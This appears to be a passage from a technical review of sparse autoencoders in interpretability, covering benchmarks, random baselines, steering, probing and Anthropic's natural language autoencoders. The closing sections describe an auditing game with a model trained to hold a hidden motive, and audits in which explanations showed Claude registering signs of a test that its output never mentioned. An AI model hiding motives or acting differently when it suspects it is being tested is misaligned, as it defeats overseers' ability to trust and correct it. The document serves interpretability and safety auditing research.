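Here each D is a block of atoms and each z is a short list of coefficients. The method limits how many blocks are active, but not how many atoms are used within each one. It keeps the k blocks whose coefficients have the largest norm, and allows negative coefficients. A single block with atoms (1,0) and (0,1) can represent every point on the circle, using coefficients cos θ and sin θ. Rotating both atoms together within their plane lets the block represent the same points with coefficients of the same norm, so only the block as a whole has a meaning.

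On artificial data made by adding lines and curved shapes together, the best-matching block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, while a TopK autoencoder recovered about 53%. This comparison favours blocks because a single atom can't represent a curved shape. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) made it fairer by also grouping the atoms of an ordinary autoencoder after training. The table gives the share of variance recovered.

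| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| Single atoms | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Atoms grouped after training | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Blocks | 0.77 | 0.77 |

However, blocks have some familiar problems. Some shapes were split between two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features, and the shapes affected varied from run to run. Fixed-size blocks also merged up to three one-dimensional features, which made those blocks polysemantic. Mixing blocks of different sizes should have solved this, but none of the four training rules that Jerpelea and Ananthram tried produced the better arrangement. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) makes the general point that even when one group has room for a whole concept, training may not put the whole concept there.

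Most tests of blocks on real models have used image models. Fel and colleagues found that visual concepts typically took up two to four dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that most features in two image models were spread over several blocks, so they had to remove several blocks at once to see an effect.

Hierarchical coding keeps single atoms but chooses them in sequence. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses a fixed number of matching pursuit steps as the encoder, so a specific atom only has to describe what a more general one left over. Each step leaves a residual perpendicular to the atom just chosen. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on an image model the error therefore kept falling as the code was allowed more atoms, while the error of ReLU autoencoders levelled off. This method suits concepts that form a tree, but it does not help with a circle such as the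 days of the week, where no day is more general than another. Jerpelea and Ananthram report that subtracting atoms in sequence also encourages a new kind of combined atom.

### What remains of "one atom, one meaning"

The idea that one atom represents one property still works when the property is either absent or present to some degree, and these results give no reason to doubt the atom for Arabic script. When an atom covers only part of a curve, its label is correct but incomplete. For example, the Wednesday atom is enough for finding texts about Wednesday, but explaining how Mistral adds two days to Monday requires the whole group of weekday atoms. A dense atom whose topic changes with the text may have no fixed label.

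Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling also explains why dictionaries differ between runs, since many arrangements of patches cover a curve equally well. For a circle, this explains little of the measured disagreement. Two sets of eight evenly spaced atoms can be offset by at most 22.5 degrees, so every atom in one set has a cosine of at least 0.92 with an atom in the other, far above the usual matching threshold of 0.7. Lim and colleagues found that crowded atoms recur more often than isolated ones, which also fits badly with the suggestion. Tiling might explain more of the disagreement for surfaces with more dimensions, where patches can be arranged more freely.

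Researchers do not yet know how much of a language model's activity has this form. Bhalla and colleagues found their manifolds using prompts written to vary one concept at a time, and Engels and colleagues tested only calendar arithmetic, so neither result shows what share of features need more than one direction.

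## Whether an atom that looks meaningful is a real feature

An atom looks meaningful when the passages that activate it most strongly have something obvious in common. It is tempting to conclude that the model has a matching feature, but that conclusion combines four claims:

1. People can label the atom.
2. The label predicts when the atom fires.
3. The atom matches one of the factors that generated the data.
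4. The model has that factor as a unit in its own computation.

An atom's label can fit its strongest activations but not most of the others. Suppose an atom is active on 10,000 tokens. The strongest 500 are chess moves, with a coefficient of 10, and the other 9,500 are prices, dates and addresses, with a coefficient of 0.5. Anyone who reads the top passages will label the atom "chess", but that label is right for only 5% of the tokens. How much this matters depends on the measure, because the weak activations make up almost half of the sum of the coefficients but less than 5% of the sum of the squared coefficients, which matters more for reconstruction. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* scores strong and ordinary activations separately, which is one way to detect the problem.

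A label can also predict an atom's firing perfectly even if the atom doesn't match a single factor in the data. For example, "blue square" is a perfect label for an atom that fires on every blue square and nothing else, but the atom mixes two factors if colour and shape vary independently.

Atoms for "blue" and "square" would match the factors in the data, but the model might not use them. Its next layer could have one detector for each combination, such as "blue square", and none for colour or shape alone. The model's units would then be combinations, even though the factors in the data are individual colours and shapes.

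Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes this last gap its main objection to dictionaries. It argues that studying activation vectors in isolation is likely to reveal features of the activations, which explain their statistical structure, rather than features of the model, which its computations use. The author agreed in the comments that this argument is not conclusive. A model that predicts text would benefit from using many of the factors that shape text, but we can't tell which ones it uses from the activation vectors alone.

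### One direction with several meanings

The pattern in an atom's strongest examples may depend on the texts searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia sentences, and novels. They represented each sentence by one vector from BERT's last layer and read the ten sentences with the highest values on a given neuron.

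For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A label based on any one collection would have seemed clear but been wrong for the other two.

To see how common this was, two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences scored highest along a direction or were chosen at random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the random samples. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

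Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction is likely to contain a cluster of related ones. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, so the cluster at the far end differs between collections. Some people also see patterns more readily than others. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per direction, while another found 1.6.

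Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. The researchers checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from the lowest fifth of a neuron's values to the highest. This held in all four collections for 1.9% of neuron-token pairs. If the fifths were ordered randomly in each collection, the expected rate would be less than one in ten million.

These results are for neurons and random directions, not atoms. Atoms should be less prone to the illusion because they are inactive on most text, whereas a neuron has some value on every sentence. But atoms can still produce it. Dorrell's atom for islands and beaches in web text fired on nested indentation in computer code. Bricken and colleagues sampled weak activations as well as strong ones, but doing so does not reveal this problem if all the samples come from one collection of text.

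### Dictionaries for models with random weights

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so a dictionary trained on it shows what score is possible without any learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each:

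- the trained model
- the model with its original weights from before training
- a copy with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- a similar copy that kept the trained vectors for converting tokens to and from the model's internal representation
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common

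A language model wrote descriptions of 100 random atoms from each dictionary. It then received new passages with some tokens marked, and used each description to predict whether the atom fired on those tokens. Scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The two versions' scores differed more for the smallest model.

The control suggests that the random models preserve token identity, since every occurrence of "file" still starts from the same vector and random layers do not erase that. For a single linear layer, multiplying the input x = Dz + noise by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W · noise. The output has a different dictionary, WD, but the same sparse code, z. Heap and colleagues also found that a small random network with a non-linear step can make its input easier to code sparsely, even if the input is unstructured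 noise. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

In the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one researcher replied that the scores are similar because single-token atoms are the easiest to label. The researcher checked three random-model atoms in the paper's appendix, and all three were of this kind. Bricken and colleagues had also found many single-token atoms in the dictionary of a one-layer model with random weights, including ones for "span", "file" and "nature". The other atoms fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as code, and the team could not find interpretations that made much sense.

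Heap and colleagues' own data support this reply. For each atom, they measured the entropy of its activity over tokens, which is zero if the atom fires on only one token and higher if its activity is spread over many. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not show the same rise. A simple statistic can therefore show a difference between trained and random models that the label scores don't.

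An atom for "file" in a random model also has a correct label. People can name it, the name predicts when it fires, and the word "file" is in the text, but the model has not learned to use it. High label scores are therefore no evidence that a model has learned to use what the labels describe, even when the labels are accurate. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that dictionaries for trained models contain more. They cite an earlier study in which dictionaries extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

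### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and restricted the dictionary. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 atoms on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and compared them with three baselines. The first kept the atoms at their random starting directions and trained only the encoder. The second let each atom move but kept its cosine similarity to its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The third fixed the encoder's directions at random and trained the thresholds and atoms.

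The table gives results for BatchTopK with 160 active atoms. Label accuracy is the share of passages for which a language model used the atom's description to predict correctly whether it would fire. The editing test replaces the coefficients for one subject with those for another, for example to move Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. Its score averages how well the edit changes the chosen fact and how well it preserves the others.

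| Dictionary | Explained variance | Label accuracy | Probing with one atom | Probing with five atoms | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Atoms kept near their start | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Atoms fixed | 0.57 | – | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | – | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matched full training on every measure. The paper's summary reports that the baselines match full training, with 0.87 against 0.90 for labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, but the probing score comes from the dictionary with fixed atoms and the other two come from the dictionary whose atoms could move a little. With five atoms, the baselines' probing scores were clearly lower than with full training. Across two models, three layers and several designs, the fully trained dictionary was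 significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one atom and in 20 of 30 on editing.

The editing score is also hard to interpret, because an edit that changes nothing preserves every other fact and so would score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, one failed dictionary explained none of the variance and had chance-level probing accuracy, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for full training. Scores at the later Gemma layer were also all close to 0.5. Only the layer 12 results show successful edits, and there the fixed atoms did little better than no edit.

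#### How random the baselines are

An atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still change substantially in training. It is 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction set by training. If that perpendicular direction matches a feature, the atom will have a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so an atom with a cosine of 0.6 has learned a great deal about the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any starting direction has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out a close match but still allows a partial one.

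They also tried tighter limits. A minimum cosine of 0.95 shrinks the free part to about 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the score for probing with one atom fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The probing and editing scores therefore depend little on how closely an atom's direction can match a feature.

The encoder explains much of this because it determines when an atom fires, and label accuracy and probing depend only on that. A dictionary with fixed atoms still has a fully trained encoder, so its atoms can fire on sensible sets of tokens even though their directions are arbitrary. Good scores for this baseline show that the tests don't measure the atoms' directions, not that random activity passes them.

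Fixing the encoder is a better test of random activity, and it made the labels much worse. Only about 30% of the atoms had a label accuracy above 0.7. That is still surprisingly many, but it fits Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that people see patterns along random directions. The number of atoms also contributes because, as Korznikov and colleagues point out, some atoms among tens of thousands will correlate with a concept by chance.

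### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can directly test whether atoms match the factors behind the data only on artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues made 100-dimensional vectors, each by adding about 20 features from a set of 3,200. They gave each dictionary the correct number of atoms and the correct L0.

| Design | Features recovered, all equally common | Features recovered, frequencies very unequal |
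|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the unequal case, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, even though one dictionary had found 43% of the features and another only 7%. Explained variance alone therefore could not show which dictionary had found more features. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on every vector, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. On real activations, however, TopK was no easier to distinguish from its frozen baselines than the other designs were.

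Recovery rates were low partly because of the feature frequencies the researchers chose, which ranged from about one vector in 300,000 to one in 16. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity, and the dictionaries mostly recovered common ones. A dictionary that finds 8% of the features may therefore still describe more than half of what is active in a typical vector.

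The vectors also combine unusually many features for their size, with 20 active in 100 dimensions, so the overlaps between features add up. By a rough calculation, dozens of inactive features have a larger inner product with a typical vector than an active feature of strength 1 contributes. This makes it very hard for a one-pass encoder to pick the right atoms, even if it has the true dictionary. The failure shows that good reconstruction does not guarantee recovery of the true features, but it does not show that recovery from Gemma's activations is equally poor.

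*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and most belong to hierarchies in which one feature implies another, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The dictionaries have only 4,096 atoms, because real dictionaries presumably also have fewer atoms than the model has features.

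Matryoshka dictionaries did best, and on average their atoms detected the closest true feature with an F1 score of up to 0.88. Linear probes trained on the true labels reached 0.97, so the vectors contained information that the dictionaries failed to separate. The F1 score covers only features that are the best match for some atom, so it can be high even when most of the 16,384 features have no atom. Korznikov and colleagues instead measured how many of the true features had an atom, which is partly why their results look so much worse.

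An encoder based on matching pursuit reconstructed the vectors best but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, it reconstructed the vectors better but matched the features less well. The encoder apparently used accidental overlaps to fit each vector with the wrong atoms. A more powerful encoder can therefore be worse at finding features, even though the amortisation gap seems to be a reason to use one.

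Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails when every vector really is a sparse sum of directions is unlikely to work on a language model. This reasoning holds only if the artificial data are no harder than real activations. They set the overlap to the level they estimate a billion features would cause in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, but nobody knows how many features Gemma has. They also accept that real models may have properties nobody has thought to include in the benchmark.

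The best design is still unsettled, even on this benchmark. When Korznikov and colleagues ran it with their own settings and a different measure of recovery, TopK came first of four designs and Matryoshka came last. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had not tested TopK.

### Testing the benchmarks

Artificial data can also show whether the usual tests give higher scores to better dictionaries. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 dictionaries on the SynthSAEBench data and added a perfect one, made from the true features and their exact strengths. Chanin then compared each dictionary's scores on three kinds of SAEBench test with how closely its atoms matched the true directions.

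- Sparse probing worked fairly well. With 16 atoms, its correlation with the true match was between 0.49 and 0.87 for features the dictionary could be expected to contain. But nearly every trained dictionary scored above 0.99 on single features, so the test could hardly distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.
- Targeted probe perturbation removes the atoms linked to one category and checks whether a classifier for that category suffers more than classifiers for related ones. At the usual setting of 10 atoms, its correlation with the true match was about zero.
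- Spurious correlation removal checks whether deleting atoms can cure a classifier of a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. With 10 atoms, the perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500, the correlation with the true match was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to score worse.

With 500 atoms, scores on both removal tests also fell as dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B trained longer. Chanin recommends abandoning these two tests. The tests' flaws weaken some earlier comparisons between designs, including part of the case for Matryoshka training. They may also explain why giving more weight to the inner groups of a Matryoshka dictionary worked puzzlingly well for removing spurious associations.

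Small differences between designs are hard to detect with the other tests too. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka designs on Gemma, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably separated the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable test of the atoms was a version of sparse probing with 113 data sets instead of the usual five.

Label scores and the editing test could not be checked in this way, because artificial features have no meaning to put into words. Label scores are repeatable, varying by only about 0.5% across five runs on the same dictionary. But a repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing, and the results from random models suggest that label scores mostly measure how easy an atom is to describe.

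### Evidence that random baselines do not match

These controls show that good reconstruction, labels or probing scores do not prove that a dictionary has found a model's features. A particular atom may still be a real feature. But an average score that a random baseline can match doesn't distinguish real features from meaningless atoms, so we need evidence that the baselines cannot reproduce.

Agreement between training runs is one kind of evidence that an atom is a real feature, though not proof. Atoms fixed at different random directions would almost never match. Korznikov and colleagues' baseline lets atoms move, but only while they keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. If two runs moved such atoms towards the same feature, the atoms would typically have a cosine of only about 0.36 with each other. Yet in Paulo and Belrose's ordinary dictionaries, a large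 share of atoms had a cosine of at least 0.7 with an atom from another run, so full training must move many atoms much further than the baseline allows. Gerasimov and colleagues' stable atoms also largely disappeared when they gave GPT-2 random weights.

Removing an atom and measuring the change in the model's output tests more directly whether the model uses that atom. A model with random weights could easily have an accurately labeled atom for Arabic characters, but removing it could not meaningfully worsen the model's predictions of Arabic, because the model cannot predict Arabic to begin with. In Bricken and colleagues' trained model, removing the Arabic atom made those predictions worse. This effect is better evidence of a real feature than the atom's label, but it doesn't establish that the model treats Arabic script as one unit rather than as several that the atom combines.

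## Whether atoms help to predict and change what a model does

Researchers compare activations to test whether an atom correlates with Portuguese text. Testing whether the model also uses the atom's direction requires editing vectors in a running model, to see if removing the atom makes the model write worse Portuguese. Even if it does, asking the model to write Portuguese might work better than using the atom, so researchers also compare the atom with simpler methods.

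### Ablation and steering

Suppose an autoencoder reconstructs the activation vector x as Dz + c. To edit atom i, researchers change its coefficient, decode the new code, and add back the original reconstruction error so that the error doesn't affect the result. The usual edits then reduce to

ablation: x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

clamping to α: x′ = x + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

adding: x′ = x + αdᵢ

The model finishes its computation from x′. Clamping and adding are both forms of steering. Anthropic used steering to increase the activation of a Golden Gate Bridge atom, producing a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in its answers.

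A small edit from x to x′ changes an output F, such as the log-probability of an answer, by about g · (x′ − x), where g is the gradient of F at x. Ablating atom i subtracts zᵢdᵢ from x, so it changes F by about −zᵢ(g · dᵢ). The atom's correlation with a concept depends only on zᵢ, but its effect on F also depends on g · dᵢ. Suppose both coordinates of a two-dimensional vector rise on Portuguese text, but the next layer uses only the first. The atom (0,1) then detects Portuguese perfectly, but removing it does not change the output.

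*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) also argues that an atom with a stronger statistical link to a behaviour need not have a larger effect on it. From ordinary text, we can learn how the output changes only along the directions in which ordinary activations vary, but an edit can move the activation vector in other directions.

*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can do this kind of research. In one task, agents built on seven models looked for an atom for Portuguese. Three found the atom that human experts had chosen, and steering with it produced fluent Portuguese. The other four submitted atoms whose activity correlated with Portuguese, but steering with them produced no Portuguese on any of six prompts.

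The gradient also changes with the text, so one atom can have different effects in different contexts. A label based on what activates the atom can't show how these effects vary. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) measures the local gradients and concludes that an atom's influence depends on context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) examines whether repeating an edit across contexts produces one reusable effect, a few related effects, or widely scattered ones.

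### Effects that come from other atoms

Ablation can understate an atom's role when several atoms share a feature, because the others still represent it after one is removed. *Many Are My Names* (2026) therefore steers in both directions instead, and counts an effect only if it appears both with and without randomness in how the model picks its words. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that an atom can also point in the right direction but fail to fire when its feature is present. Ablating it then does nothing, though steering along it might work.

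Ablation can also overstate an atom's role, as when removing one of Delisle and Tan's tiles breaks a cancellation between atoms. Steering has a similar problem, because adding αdᵢ also changes the encoder's score for another atom j by α(wⱼ · dᵢ), where wⱼ is j's encoder row. With α = 100 and an inner product of 0.05, the score rises by 5, which may be enough to activate atom j. Later layers can respond to that change too, so the new behaviour may not come from the concept on atom i's label.

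*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict the side effects of steering in advance. It cites a 2024 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in which steering improved a targeted safety behaviour but made unrelated abilities worse. Researchers can also search for a steering direction that disturbs other atoms less, but *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that this would not solve the deeper problem of atoms whose meaning changes with context.

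*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that how close an atom is to its neighbours in the dictionary partly predicts how much steering it needs for a fixed effect. The rank correlation reached an absolute value of 0.55 on Gemma-2 models but only 0.27 on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-8B, closeness predicted whether an atom could steer the model at all, but not how much steering it needed.

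### Detecting known concepts

Researchers can train a linear probe on a few entries of z instead of on the coordinates of x. Since the encoder computes z from x, z can't contain more information than x. But researchers hoped that readable atoms would help the probe learn the right pattern when labelled data were scarce or misleading.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether atoms help with prediction on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 atoms whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared this with methods that used the activation vector directly, including logistic regression,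 nearest neighbours and small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who chooses a method for each task by its score on validation data, and asked whether adding atom probes to the options improved the final test score. Picking the best of many atom probes after the fact would have overstated their performance. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose atom probes for 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without them. Adding atom probes brought no meaningful gain with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, atom probes did not help when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed in kind from the training data.

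In one of those last tests, an atom that fired on the phrase "living room" almost perfectly separated English sentences that mention a living room from those that don't (AUROC 0.99). AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. On French translations the figure fell to 0.64, because the atom did not fire on the French phrase. "Mentions of living rooms" was a fair description of the English examples, but the atom's response depended on the language as well as the meaning.

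An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for atoms by taking each atom's highest value over a whole passage. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token, and their atom probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking the highest value instead raised this to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probe a good way to combine tokens. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, promising results for atoms kept disappearing once the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.

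### Detecting harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in March 2025 on a single task: detecting when users ask a chat model for something harmful, including requests that use a jailbreak. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters.

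A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single atom could fit even the training set. About 20 atoms together fitted it and did well on prompts similar to it, but did clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the full reconstruction instead of the original vector. This lowered the AUROC on new prompts by 0.048, so the reconstruction had lost some relevant information. That loss can't be the whole explanation, because these probes still did well. Harmful intent may also be a mixture of many concepts that no short list of atoms covers, and atoms can represent misleading patterns as easily as useful ones.

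The atoms did help to clean the data. One of the atoms that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed such differences before the final comparison between the dictionary and the linear probe, so the probe also benefited from the dictionary.

### Steering towards known concepts

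*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts. The concepts came from the labels of atoms in Gemma 2 dictionaries, which should have favoured the atoms. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept. For steering, each method was used to add the concept to answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

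| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Atom with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Atom that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both tasks from labelled examples. Difference in means takes the average vector for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it.

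The atom that carried a concept's label was often not the best atom for detecting it, so many of the labels were poor. Choosing atoms that were better detectors raised the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. The linear probe, which uses no dictionary, was one of the best detectors and one of the worst ways to steer, so the gap between detecting and steering is not specific to sparse autoencoders.

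### Choosing atoms by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, reply that earlier studies chose the wrong atoms. For each atom, they list the 20 tokens that its direction would promote if one applied the model's final output weights to it. The input score is the share of the atom's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they steer strongly with the atom after the words "In my experience," and compute

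(1 − r/V) · p

before and after. Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r is its rank, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase.

In Gemma 2, atoms in early layers tended to have high input scores and atoms in late layers high output scores, but few atoms had both. One atom in layer 8 fired on "primary" and had an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". An atom in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. With moderate steering on this atom, the model wrote a sensible sentence about a girl's messy hair.

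Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only atoms with an output score of at least 0.1.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Atoms, Arad and colleagues, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Atoms, Arad and colleagues, filtered | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
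| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering helped, but at layer 31 about three quarters of the gain over the original figure was there before any filtering. Arad and colleagues drew their own sample of instructions and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, while the scores for the other methods come from the original study. Concepts whose atoms fail the filter still have no good atom, and the filtered average leaves them out, while the other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts.

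Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blame the labels instead. They matched atoms to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these atoms came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though still below prompting. They also filtered atoms by output score, but omitting that step made only a modest difference. So atoms chosen by when they fire can steer well if the labels are good. This is hard to reconcile with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that activations do little to predict how well an atom steers, although Jørgensen and Hansen tested only concepts that the dictionary captured especially well.

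*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the atoms with the highest correlation scores were not the best choice across several tasks. Other atoms that point in a similar direction to a linear probe, perhaps because one feature has split between them, steered about as well. Better-chosen atoms strengthen the evidence that dictionaries contain directions the model uses, but they don't make atoms the best practical tool. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as controlled damage to the model. A fair test of any one atom would also include a random control, because Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionaries did well at editing.

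### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, point out that all these comparisons begin with a known concept. If we already know we want to detect basketball players, we can collect examples and train a probe. A dictionary is more useful when we don't know which concept matters, because it supplies a long but manageable list of candidates.

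Their main example is a method for generating hypotheses from text. It trains a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of texts such as news headlines, selects the atoms that best predict how many readers clicked, and has a language model describe them. Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protest attract more readers. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful.

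Other researchers have used the same approach to examine models and their training data:

- In data on which of two answers people prefer, atoms revealed that toxic responses often won and that responses stressing environmental sustainability often lost.
- In a comparison of two sizes of the OLMo 2 model, atoms showed that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts.
- In a study of Claude, an atom for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line of a couplet that would end in that word, which suggested that it planned the rhyme. Interventions confirmed this.

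An unreliable atom does less harm in this kind of work because researchers can test the hypothesis without it. If the "protest" atom misses half the headlines about protest, for example, they can label all the headlines directly. Direct labeling catches false discoveries, but it doesn't reveal rare concepts that have no atom, since those never become hypotheses to test.

Researchers can also make some of these discoveries with simpler methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found an atom that fired on ungrammatical sentences which a standard grammar data set had marked as correct. They used a vote among three language models to estimate that about 25% of the labels were wrong. The atom classified the mislabelled sentences much more accurately than an ordinary probe, but the probe's disagreements with the labels had also exposed the problem. In another data set, they used a punctuation atom to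 discover that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human ones in a space. They reached the same conclusion by looking at the tokens that most activated an ordinary probe. However, a dictionary can separate several patterns at once, whereas an ordinary probe gives only one direction per question.

### How laboratories use dictionaries now

Smith and colleagues gave fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing their own results and the other negative findings. They thought it significant that most clear successes came from narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). They still use dictionaries to explore puzzling behaviour and faulty data sets, and think linear probes could monitor the most capable models for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

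*Qwen-Scope*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a procedure that compares activations on examples with and without a behaviour, picks the atoms that differ most, and adds or subtracts their directions. Because the procedure selects atoms by when they fire, each atom's effect on the model still has to be tested.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that replaces the sparse code with text. Two copies of a language model are trained together. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector and writes an explanation of it. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the explanation alone. Reinforcement learning rewards explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions.

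Text explanations can express relations that readers would have to infer from a list of atoms, and they need no labels afterwards. Anthropic tested the method in an auditing game, in which an auditor had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the explanations, and less than 3% with other interpretability tools. Auditors in earlier experiments had succeeded with such tools, but they did so by using them to find the revealing training data.

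Anthropic has also used the method in pre-release safety audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of explanations mentioned signs of a test, although Claude's own output never did. The figure was 26% on a standard coding benchmark and under 1% in real conversations, so the verbaliser does not mention such signs everywhere. But the verbaliser is also a language model, and it might infer from a vector's content that a scenario looks artificial even if the model under study had not.

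The explanations can also be wrong. One mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. As with dictionaries, accurate reconstruction does not prove that an explanation is true.

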